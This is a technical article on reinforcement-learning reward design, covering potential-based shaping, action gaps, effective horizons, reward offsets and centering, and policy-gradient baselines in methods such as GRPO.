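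Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the optimal values. If a demonstrator chose an action in 30 per cent of its visits to a state, they use the recorded outcomes for that 30 per cent. For the other 70 per cent, they assume that the action would have given the highest possible reward and led to the best possible next state. They do this for every action and take the highest result in each state, working backwards from the end of the episode. If they have data from several demonstrators, they keep the lowest bound. For the walking robot, the bounds are far above the true values, but the differences between them are right, and those differences determine the shaping reward.

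Their learning algorithm is a form of Q-learning with an exploration bonus. It uses these bounds as a shaping potential and as a limit on the learned values, and it uses the highest bound to set the size of the bonus. The Q-table starts at zero but, by Wiewiora's equivalence, the shaping has the same effect as starting an unshaped table at the upper bounds, apart from the limit on the values. The agent therefore starts out optimistic, but less so than if every value began at the maximum conceivable return.

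For the regret bound, Li and colleagues require the potential to lie between the optimal value and the episode length H in every state. The bound adds up a contribution from each inferior action in each state. For the actions that the potential helps to rule out, the contribution is of order

H⁵ log(SAT) / Δ

where Δ is the smallest action gap for that action and state over the steps of an episode, and T here counts steps. For the others, it is of order H⁶ log(SAT)/Δ, as it is for all inferior actions without shaping. With episodes of 50 steps, a useful potential can therefore lower the contribution of an action by a factor of 50, before constants. If the potential doesn't help to rule out any actions, the bound shows no improvement.

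They tested the algorithm on grids with wind that only the demonstrators could see. In an empty grid, potentials taken directly from the demonstrators' values worked about as well as the upper bounds. In three grids with lava, the learner did much better with the upper bounds. One demonstrator had crossed a dangerous area by moving only when there was no wind. The learner couldn't see the wind, so potentials based on this demonstrator's success drew it towards the lava. With the upper bounds, it learned to take the safe route.

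The version without shaping did badly on every grid, but Li and colleagues expected this, because that version assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and the grids included penalties. The comparison between different potentials is fairer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shaped reward, because a misleading potential also set the wrong bonus and the wrong limit on the learned values.

### When the agent knows the potential

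If the agent knows the potential, it can undo the shaping. After a step from s to s′ with a shaped reward of r′, it calculates

r = r′ − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)

which is the original reward. It can then run any algorithm on r and take the same actions as an agent that received the original reward from the start. An agent with the original reward can likewise add the shaping term itself. Whatever one agent can achieve with one of the rewards, another can achieve with the other. For an agent that knows the potential and makes good use of it, shaping therefore can't make a task easier or harder.

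This also applies to Dai and Walter's regret bound, as long as both rewards stay within the required limits. An agent that knows the potential can run UCRL2 on either reward, so it can get the smaller of the two bounds whichever reward the designer supplies.

Shaping can still help if the potential contains knowledge about the task that the agent lacks. It can also help an agent whose starting assumptions don't suit the original reward. The second effect can be large even with a perfect potential, as Müller and Kudenko found on their 25-by-25 grid. Starting Q-values of zero worked far better than −1 or 1, and values slightly below zero worked better still. The best action in each state has a shaped value of 0, so if the Q-values start at zero, it ties with untried actions. If they start slightly lower, its value rises above those of untried actions as soon as the agent tries it. An unshaped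 agent could get the same benefit by starting its Q-values slightly below the optimal values of the states.

A designer who can change the algorithm therefore doesn't need to put the hint in the reward. One reason to do so anyway is that a mistake in a potential is less dangerous than a mistake in a limit on the values. Suppose the right branch at a fork is worth 10 and the left branch 9.5, but the designer's estimate for the right branch is only 6, with β = 1.5. UCBVI-Shaped's estimate for the right branch can then never exceed 1.5 × 6 = 9. Once it has learned the left branch's value, it will go left in every episode and lose 0.5 each time. If the same estimates are used as a potential, without clipping, going right is still optimal, and an agent that keeps exploring can eventually learn this.

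This protection matters more as designers turn to automatic sources of hints. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains potentials from a model that processes images and text, for tasks that reward the agent only at a goal. However wrong these potentials are, the ranking of policies stays the same, provided final states have potential zero. The method also keeps improving the potential during training, relying on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The shaping terms still cancel if each step subtracts the potential the state had when the agent arrived. Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one can add new knowledge throughout training, and Müller and Kudenko note that changing the initial Q-values can't reproduce its effect.

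## Five thousand correct rewards for one grid world

Sowerby and colleagues start from a target policy, rather than adding a potential to an existing reward function. They call a reward function correct if it makes that policy optimal, and ask which correct reward function an agent learns from fastest.

Their first experiment uses a small textbook grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal while avoiding lava. A move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and slips to each side 10 per cent of the time. They drew about 10 million reward functions, giving every square a random number between −1 and 1, and found that 5,000 were correct. They ran Q-learning on each of these for 10,000 steps and counted the steps at which the agent's highest-rated action was correct, rather than adding up the reward it earned. With enough experience, all 5,000 lead to the same policy, but the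 counts differed widely.

These rewards only have to give the same best action in each square, so they can rank the other policies differently, unlike two rewards related by a potential.

### A discount factor for the reward

Q-learning and similar algorithms converge faster with a lower discount factor. Sowerby and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as part of the task, so the agent must learn with γ and the designer can't lower it. But the designer can choose a reward function under which a more short-sighted agent would still behave correctly. They define the subjective discount, γ̃, as the smallest number such that the target policy is optimal for every discount factor from γ̃ up to γ.

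Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 10, and the designer wants it to wait. Waiting is better if 10γ¹⁰ is more than 1, so the subjective discount is about 0.79. Raising the later reward to 50 lowers the subjective discount to about 0.68.

Among the random reward functions, a low subjective discount reliably went with fast learning, although the correlation wasn't perfect. The lowest subjective discounts that random search found were around 0.55.

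### Finding a reward with a linear program

To get lower values, Sowerby and colleagues turned the search into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. They describe each state by features, such as being the goal or being lava, and give each feature i a reward R(i). The value of a state under the target policy is then

V(s) = the sum over features of D(s, i) × R(i)

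where D(s, i) is how often the agent can expect to meet feature i from s onwards, with later visits discounted. If the agent first takes some other action a, a similar number Dₐ(s, i) replaces D(s, i). These numbers depend only on the transitions, the target policy and the discount factor, so the designer can calculate them before choosing any rewards. The program then looks for the rewards that make δ as large as possible, subject to

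the sum of D(s, i) × R(i) ≥ the sum of Dₐ(s, i) × R(i) + δ

for every state and every wrong action, once with the numbers for γ and once with those for γ̃. If δ is positive, the target policy is optimal at both discount factors, and every action gap is at least δ. (The program doesn't check the values in between, as the definition of γ̃ requires.) All rewards must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise the program could increase δ forever by multiplying them.

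The designer supplies γ̃, so they have to run the program repeatedly to find a low one. A lower γ̃ tends to leave a smaller gap, so Sowerby and colleagues required δ to be at least 0.01.

On the lava grid, the program reduced the subjective discount to practically zero. Its reward was −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava, instead of the original −0.04, 1 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, agents averaged 88,364 correct actions with the new reward and 83,666 with the original, which is 29 per cent fewer mistakes. If we rescale the new reward so that the goal is worth 1 again, it becomes −0.036 per step and −1.63 for lava, so the main change is a heavier penalty for lava.

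The program needs the target policy and all the transition probabilities in advance. A designer who has both could give the agent the policy directly, so the method is more useful for studying what good rewards look like. Sowerby and colleagues did this on a chain of 60 squares.

### The same ranking at three scales

The agent starts at the left end of the chain and has to reach the goal at the right end. It can move left or right, every move succeeds, and γ is 0.95. The table lists the rewards compared in the paper. The gap for even subgoals is calculated from the paper's set-up, and the last two gaps follow from the limit on δ.

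| Reward | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 | none |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| 1 at the goal and −1 per step | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |
| The same, with 19 equal subgoals | about 0.004 | 0.9510 |
| The same, with 19 rising subgoals | at least 0.01 | 0.8232 |
| A separate reward for every square | at least 0.01 | 0.2128 |

Agents learned at similar speeds from the step penalty and from the combination in the third row, which the linear program chose. They learned more slowly from the goal reward. This ordering matches Koenig and Simmons's theorem, and Sowerby and colleagues also present it as support for their two measures.

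But the goal reward, the discounted step penalty and their combination always rank policies in the same order, because their returns here differ only by a constant and a factor of 20 or 21. The gap in return between the best move and a wrong one is smallest at the left end, 59 moves from the goal, where a wrong move wastes one step. Under the goal reward this gap is 0.95⁵⁹ − 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.0024. It is 20 times as large under the step penalty and 21 times as large under the combination.

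The subjective discounts of these three rewards depend on the threshold of 0.01. Moving right is optimal on this chain for any discount factor above zero, so without the threshold all three would have a subjective discount of practically zero. The step penalty's subjective discount, 0.9249, is the discount factor at which its smallest gap equals 0.01. With a threshold of 0.001, the subjective discount would be 0.889 for the step penalty and 0.931 for the goal reward.

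### Testing the action gap

Large gaps should help. Farahmand points out in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent choosing between two actions picks the right one as long as its estimate of each action's value is off by less than half the gap. If small gaps are rare, the agent's policy can be nearly optimal long before its Q-values are accurate. In Farahmand's example, a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the error in the Q-values shrinks in proportion to 0.95ᵏ after k rounds of calculation, while the loss from acting on them shrinks roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k).

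The argument is about how accurate the estimates must be, so the effect of a larger gap depends on whether the errors grow too. In the two-button example at the start, the noise in the rewards stayed the same while the gap shrank, and learning became much slower. The chain has no noise. Raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 makes every gap exactly as large as under the step penalty. But if the table starts at zero, it also makes every entry 20 times as large at every stage of learning, so an agent that chooses by comparing entries makes the same moves and learns no faster.

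A penalty of 0.05 per step has the same gaps as a goal reward of 1, but the agent searches just as it would with a penalty of 1. The twentyfold difference in gap therefore can't explain why agents learn faster from the step penalty. Starting values of zero can explain it, because they are optimistic when each step is penalised. An agent learning from the goal reward moves at random until it first reaches the goal, which takes 3,540 steps on average on this chain.

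van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the gap explanation by experiment. Their learner updated every action in every state of a 50-state chain in turn, so exploration played no part. With a plain table, it did well at every discount factor. When neighbouring states shared parts of their estimates, it failed at low discount factors, where the gaps are small.

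Small gaps don't seem to be the cause, because multiplying all the rewards by 100 widened the gaps but made no significant difference. Nor did adding 100 to all the Q-values, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the problem is how much the gaps differ from state to state. A version of Q-learning that evens out the gaps by storing values on a logarithmic scale worked much better at low discount factors. This explanation doesn't distinguish the goal reward from the step penalty either, because the gap next to the goal is 38 times the gap at the start under both.

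### Subgoals and dense rewards

The action gap is more informative when rewards differ in more than scale. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal on every third square of the chain and gave each one a reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for an ordinary square. Agents learned more slowly than they did without subgoals.

From the first subgoal, walking straight to the goal is worth −16.88, while shuttling forever between that square and the next is worth −16.92, because the agent keeps returning to the smaller penalty. A policy within 0.05 of optimal may therefore never reach the goal. Without subgoals, the corresponding values are −18.87 and −20, so the agent gains much more by reaching the goal.

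Raising the subgoal reward from −0.7 to −0.68 would make shuttling the better policy, so Sowerby and colleagues' example is close to the point where the reward stops being correct. Giving each subgoal a reward of −0.9 would make the smallest gap about 0.075, larger than the 0.051 without subgoals. Their result is a good reason to be wary of high subgoal rewards, but it doesn't show that equal subgoal rewards always slow learning.

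When the linear program set the reward for each subgoal separately, the rewards rose towards the goal and agents learned significantly faster. Each subgoal had a higher reward than the one before, which made going back less attractive. The rise also offset the discounting of the final reward.

In the last version, every square had its own reward. The program produced a jagged pattern, in which rewards climbed steeply over a few squares, dropped and climbed again. This allowed large increases from one square to the next while keeping every reward between −1 and 1. All the rewards before the goal were negative, so the agent had no reason to stay on those squares. Agents learned faster from this reward than from the sparse ones. They learned much more slowly from another dense reward, which Sowerby and colleagues had chosen for its near-zero action gap, so giving feedback on every square isn't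 enough by itself to make learning fast.

### How soon the rewards reveal the right action

The idea behind the subjective discount is older. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward horizon as the number of steps an agent has to consider to find the best next action in any state that the optimal policy visits. The returns must also vary little enough that the agent can tell the best policy from the others. The horizon is 1 if every reward immediately reveals whether an action was right, and the length of the task if all the useful feedback comes at the end.

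Laud and DeJong give an algorithm that tries every possible plan up to the reward horizon. Its learning time depends on the states that good policies are likely to visit, not on the total number of states. However, it grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and fixed outcomes, there are about a million plans of ten steps but only 64 of three steps. A reward change should therefore speed up learning if it brings informative feedback closer to the action responsible.

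They tested this with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, using extra rewards they already knew were helpful. When these came after every action, the walker needed 1,400 episodes to average 11 metres. It needed 2,700 episodes when they came after every fifth action, 4,500 when they came after every fifteenth, and 7,000 without them. However, each delayed reward was the average over the interval, not the sum, so the walker also received less extra reward in total. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of delay from the effect of weaker feedback. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) reports that shorter reward horizons also led to faster learning in a grid world with random outcomes.

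On Sowerby and colleagues' chain, the reward horizon is about the same under the goal reward and the step penalty, because under either reward, all plans of the same length earn the same total until the goal is within reach. One reward is harder to learn from than the other there because of the starting values, which neither the reward horizon nor the action gap takes into account.

### Why the lowest discount wasn't the best

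Sowerby and colleagues also ran the linear program on the lava grid for a range of subjective discounts. Agents learned fastest from a reward with an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest. They suggest this may be because planning less far ahead can lead to better policies, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) found in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

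The agents in that work estimate the transition probabilities from limited data and then calculate the best policy for the estimated task. The planning horizon is the discount factor they use in this calculation, which can be lower than the one used to measure their performance. When the planning discount is low, only a few policies can be optimal across all possible transition probabilities. At zero, the only one is to take the highest immediate reward, provided there are no ties. Near 1, with two actions and ten states, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal, so there are more ways for errors in the data to make the agent choose a bad one.

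Jiang and colleagues prove a two-term bound on the loss. As the planning discount approaches the real discount, one term falls and the other rises because of errors in the estimated transitions. In their experiments on random tasks, an intermediate discount worked best, and the best discount rose as the agent got more data.

A reward with a low subjective discount helps such a planner, because the planner can use a low discount and still find the target policy if its estimates are accurate. The error term in the bound contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 at γ = 0.95 and about 5 at γ = 0.55. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* also identifies features of a task that limit the loss from short planning when the transitions are known. Some of these features depend only on the reward function.

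Sowerby and colleagues' Q-learner, however, always uses the real discount factor, so changing the subjective discount changes its reward but not its planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues' count of policies, by contrast, assumes a fixed reward. The trade-off in the linear program is a simpler explanation. A lower γ̃ tends to shrink the action gap, and a smaller gap is harder to detect on a grid where moves sometimes slip. No one has directly tested either explanation.

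### The effective horizon

A reward can come long after an action and still be easy to learn from, if the rest of the agent's behaviour doesn't matter much. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, account for this in their measure of difficulty. They start from a simple algorithm called GORP, for tasks where each action has a fixed outcome and episodes last T steps. From the current state, GORP tries every sequence of k actions m times, acting at random after each try until the episode ends. It averages the total rewards for each sequence, keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and moves on to the next step.

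With A actions, GORP needs T² × Aᵏ × m steps in all. The effective horizon H combines k and m into one number:

H = k + log_A(m)

using the values that give the smallest H while leaving GORP at least a 50 per cent chance of finding an optimal policy. The number of steps is then T² × Aᴴ. For example, if there are three actions and GORP needs k = 1 and m = 27, then H is 4. For episodes of 100 steps, that comes to 810,000 steps.

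H is about the length of the episode if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, and small if every correct action earns 1. Giving the agent all those rewards together at the end doesn't change H, because GORP adds up the rewards over the whole episode, but it would raise the reward horizon from 1 to T. Laud and DeJong's walker suggests that delay matters for Q-learning, which passes rewards back one step at a time.

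Laidlaw and colleagues compared their measure with the performance of two deep-learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, on 155 tasks from video games and grid worlds. PPO adjusts a policy directly, without choosing actions by their Q-values. In 104 of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The best earlier measure, which resembles the reward horizon, had correlations of 0.69 for PPO and 0.58 for DQN.

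*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the measure to random outcomes. It replaces m with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best when the agent plans k steps ahead and then acts at random. It also rescales total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying every reward by 20 has no effect. Rescaling the optimal action gaps on Sowerby and colleagues' chain in a similar way would remove the difference between the goal reward and the step penalty. Possible returns span 1 under the goal reward and 20 under the step penalty, and dividing each gap by its span gives 0.0024 for both.

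Predicting the effect of a reward change was harder than predicting which tasks are difficult. In the 2023 study of fixed outcomes, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds, using potentials such as the number of open doors or minus the distance to the goal. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. With the earlier measure, it was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

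The size of the predicted change was typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change was typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3 and 1.9. These figures include only tasks that an algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so they exclude any case where shaping turned failure into success.

A potential that is zero in final states can't change the effective horizon, because it lowers all the totals that GORP compares by the same amount. Laidlaw and colleagues' shaping formula doesn't set the final potential to zero. An agent that runs out of time near the goal therefore scores more than one that runs out of time far away, and an agent can gain by opening a door it doesn't need. Any real change in the effective horizon has to come from these nonzero final potentials.

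## Adding the same constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding the same number c to every reward raises the discounted return of every policy by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ). In episodes of exactly T steps, it also raises every return by the same amount, which is cT without discounting. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same in both cases.

If the agent can affect when an episode ends, it collects the constant more times in a longer episode. Suppose an agent can finish a job in 3 steps for a total reward of 10, quit after 1 step for 0, or stall until the 100-step limit for 0.

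- Adding 1 to every reward makes stalling best, with a total of 100 against 13 for finishing.
- Adding −6 to every reward makes quitting best, with a total of −6 against −8 for finishing.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by giving final states a potential of zero, which a plain constant doesn't do.

The problem arises in practice when an algorithm learns the reward from data. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents to imitate demonstrations using learned rewards. When these rewards were always positive, agents ran to the time limit and failed to learn any of the tasks. Always-negative rewards worked well if completing the task was the only way to end an episode. If there were other ways, agents ended episodes sooner but succeeded less often than with rewards that could take either sign. *DERAIL* (2020), a set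 of diagnostic tasks, includes a test for this bias. The agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode, and every step gives a reward of 1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that is biased towards ending episodes does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is 1.

Rewards fitted to people's preferences have a similar weakness. If people compare stretches of behaviour of equal length, adding a constant to the learned reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the data can't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating a finished episode as if it continued forever with a reward of 0, which gives the other rewards a fixed reference point.

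Designers sometimes add a constant on purpose, such as the survival bonus that simulated walkers often get for every step on which they haven't fallen. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and excluded the bonus when scoring the trained walkers. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus, the agent had trouble discovering even a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task.

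### Learning the offset

Adding a constant can slow learning even where it doesn't change the ranking. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, every value rises by 100. The action gaps stay the same, but an agent whose estimates start at zero also has to learn the extra 100.

Q-learning does this slowly. If every entry in the table is too low by x, the target for each update is too low by γx, so the agent sees an error of only (1 − γ)x. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of that error, or 0.1 per cent of x. Halving the offset takes about 690 updates of every entry. The agent updates some entries more often than others, and the resulting differences can hide the much smaller differences between actions. (For a table, adding c has the same effect as lowering all the starting values by c/(1 − γ), an idea that *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear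 Reward Shaping* (2022) applies to deep Q-learning.)

Many tasks have such an offset before anyone adds a constant. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states in which one step gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0, so the average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so nearly all of each value is the shared offset of 100. Subtracting it leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

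They propose estimating the average reward and subtracting it from every reward before learning. The simplest estimate is a running average of the rewards so far. This works if the agent is learning about the policy it is following, but Q-learning learns about the greedy policy while following a more exploratory one. In a test with seven states, the policy under evaluation earned 0.25 per step, but the running average settled at about 0.5, which is what the policy collecting the data earned. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.25 in the average leaves an offset of 25 in the values.

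Naik and colleagues therefore also adjust the average using the error in the Q-values. If R̄ is the current estimate of the average reward, the error after a step is

δ = r − R̄ + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The agent adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to R̄, where α is the learning rate and η sets how fast the average adapts. If rewards in every state are higher than the agent expects, R̄ rises on every step, and this one number corrects the offset for all states at once.

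Naik and colleagues tested centering on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs that pay different amounts for a limited number of servers. Ordinary Q-learning got worse as the discount factor approached 1, and Q-learning with centering did at least as well as ordinary Q-learning at every discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the learned values in states the agent visited late in training were about 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward substantially changed ordinary Q-learning's performance, even though they subtracted the constant again for scoring. With centering, the learning curves were similar for all the shifts.

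The results were much the same when the agent had to push a puck to moving targets or balance a pendulum. In a game of catching falling fruit, where a catch gives 1 and a miss gives −1, a linear version of ordinary Q-learning did well even with high discount factors. Subtracting 2 from every reward made its performance depend heavily on the discount factor, and centering the rewards removed this effect.

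Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with four deep-learning algorithms and 15 simulated robot tasks. If a robot fell and had to start again, it received a penalty and the task continued, so adding a constant didn't change which policy was best. Adding 100 to every reward made the final policy worse in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. On one running task, it removed between 55 and 96 per cent of the improvement over random behaviour, depending on the algorithm. With centering, the same shift changed the results on that task by less than 5 per cent.

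An offset of 100 is large for that task, where the trained agents earned only about 4 to 13 per step. Centering also helped without any added constant, though usually much less. The average improvement ranged from 9 per cent for PPO to 158 per cent for the SAC algorithm, but SAC's average falls to about 7 per cent if one swimming task is excluded.

Centering, which subtracts the average reward from every reward, preserves the optimal policies only in problems where adding a constant does. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid world where the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Centering makes every reward zero, so all policies become equally good.

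### Constants in policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the basic method, REINFORCE, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r, and changes the policy's parameters by

α(r − b)∇log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of the action and ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes it more likely. The number b is a baseline, which the designer subtracts from the reward. Subtracting a baseline of 10 is the same as adding −10 to every reward, so results about baselines are also results about constants.

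On average, adding a constant c to every reward has no effect on this update. Its average contribution is c times the sum of π(a)∇log π(a) over all actions. Each term in the sum equals ∇π(a), and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero.

However, an agent never makes the average update. Suppose it chooses between a right action and a wrong one, each with a probability of 50 per cent. A single parameter, θ, sets the odds, and α is 0.4. The table shows the change in θ after one choice, with the new probability of the right action in brackets.

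| Rewards for right and wrong | After choosing right | After choosing wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.2 (55%) | 0 (50%) | +0.1 |
| 11 and 10 | +2.2 (90%) | −2.0 (12%) | +0.1 |
| 11 and 10, with a baseline of 10.5 | +0.1 (52.5%) | +0.1 (52.5%) | +0.1 |

With rewards of 11 and 10, the agent strongly reinforces whichever action it takes first. If that is the wrong one, it has only a 12 per cent chance of choosing the right action on the next step, and it may reinforce the wrong action several more times before it tries the alternative. Subtracting the baseline of 10.5, the average reward under the current policy, makes the update go in the right direction whichever action the agent takes.

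Researchers usually describe baselines as a way to reduce the variance of updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that a baseline can also determine which policy the agent ends up with. They mostly study the natural policy gradient, which in effect divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. In a problem with two actions and rewards of 1 and 0, they set the baseline to −1, which is equivalent to adding 1 to both rewards. After 200 steps, 5, 14 or 22 per cent of the runs had settled on the wrong action, depending on the step size.

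They prove that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent may choose the wrong action forever. Each wrong choice lowers θ by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of the right action shrinks exponentially during a run of wrong choices. The probabilities of trying it on each later step then have a finite sum, so the agent may never try it again. The ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the right action in this problem, but with a negative baseline it can stay near the wrong one for a long time.

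Variance can't explain these failures. Chung and colleagues used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and calculated the baseline that minimises the variance. Raising or lowering that baseline by 0.5 increases the variance by the same amount. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, but some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the action worth 0.7. Chung and colleagues also prove that a baseline between 0.7 and 1 always leads to the best action, because only the best action then gets a positive update. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two best actions are worth.

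They found a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the most valuable goal farthest away. Agents with low baselines stopped exploring sooner and collected less reward, and those with the lowest baseline learned a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines did better but didn't fully settle on the optimal policy.

The usual baseline is the policy's own average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this baseline allows the natural policy gradient to reach an optimal policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the paper attributes the benefit to less aggressive updates.

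### Comparing answers within a group

A common method for training language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), removes constants automatically. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a checker or another model scores them. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which replaces r − b in the update:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

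If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for the rest. Scores of 15, 5, 5 and 5 give the same advantages. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every score, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive multiplier, even if the constant or multiplier differs from prompt to prompt.

This also means that scores of 0.51 and 0.50 can have as much influence as scores of 1 and 0. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread, so it cancels only added constants. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) notes that if scores are 1 or 0 and a fraction p of the answers is correct, Dr. GRPO gives each correct answer a weight of 1 − p and each wrong answer a weight of −p.

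Under either method, a designer who wants a constant to affect training has to add it after subtracting the group mean. The designer may have reason to do this when the answers come from an older version of the model.

### Offsets when the data are out of date

Generating and scoring answers is slow, so developers often train a model on answers from an earlier version, which is called off-policy training. The average contribution of a constant is then no longer zero. In the two-action example, if the older policy chose the right action with probability q and the current one chooses it with probability p, a constant c adds c(q − p) times the step size to the average change in θ. A positive constant moves the current policy towards the older one, and a negative constant moves it further away.

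*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) analyses where this leads if training continues on the same data. If the baseline is below the older policy's average reward, the final policy is at least as good as the older one. With a baseline at or above that average, the final policy typically collapses to a single answer, which may not be the best.

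For example, suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the older policy gives them with probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 per cent. Its average reward is 0.45. If the baseline is also 0.45, training favours the answer with the largest value when its probability is multiplied by its reward minus the baseline. This value is 0.055 for the best answer and 0.125 for the second, so the final policy never gives the best answer. With a baseline of 0, the final policy gives the best answer 22 per cent of the time and the second 78 per cent. If this policy then supplies the data for another round, the best answer's probability rises further.

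A baseline just below the critical value can still be too high. In this example, the best answer disappears even with a baseline of 0.4. Arnal and colleagues saw the same risk in a problem with 100 actions and a critical value of about 0.54. Over 40 rounds of training, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to worse policies than baselines of 0.5 or less. But a very low baseline slows progress.

They also trained Llama and Qwen language models on mathematics problems, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong ones −1. The model that wrote the answers was up to 250 training steps behind the model being trained. Accuracy improved as the baseline approached the group mean from below, then collapsed when the baseline reached it. With Llama, all seven runs that used the group mean collapsed, while runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable. They recommend a baseline about this far below the mean, though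 they say larger experiments are needed.

The offset has a side effect on prompts that the model can't solve. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the group mean is −1 and every answer gets a weight of 0.1, so training makes all of these wrong answers more likely. Without the offset, the group would have no effect.

Arnal and colleagues got better results with their method than with GRPO, but a later comparison was mixed. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), their method averaged 48.4 per cent on seven mathematics tests, against 46.4 for GRPO. It did better on four of the tests, including school-level problems, and worse on the three drawn from the AMC and AIME competitions.

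The advice to use a low baseline applies when the data come from a fixed older policy, because a low baseline then pulls the agent towards that policy's whole range of answers. Chung and colleagues found that low baselines make agents settle too early, but their agents learned from their own latest actions. In that case, a low baseline reinforces whatever the agent just did, which makes it do the same thing again.

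*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise treats the lowered baseline as an extra incentive to imitate older answers. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, explain why imitation can help. Their analysis adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model. At the optimal policy, the score minus the penalty is the same for every answer the reference model could give. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives zero for every answer, so the optimal policy does not change, whichever model generated the answers.

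However, they have to assume that the data cover the answers of every policy the model could learn to guarantee that training finds a near-optimal policy. Lowering the baseline relaxes this requirement. The model then does nearly as well as any policy whose own answers the data cover, because imitation discourages answers for which the data contain little evidence. The offset in their theorem shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so it matters less as the data grow. They report no experiments, and their proofs assume that the same actions always have the same results, which is true of writing text but not of every task language models perform.

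One can also weight each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. Adding a constant then again has no effect on average, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted updates. But an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, the short pieces of text that the model generates one at a time. If the current model gives each token a probability 2 per cent higher than the older model did, an answer of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about 400 million.

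## Reward models that rank answers alike but teach at different speeds

The gaps between a reward model's scores can matter as much as their order. A language model may improve quickly when trained on one reward model and hardly at all when trained on another that ranks every pair of answers the same way. Subtracting an average from every score leaves the gaps unchanged.

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, usually another language model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model being trained then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

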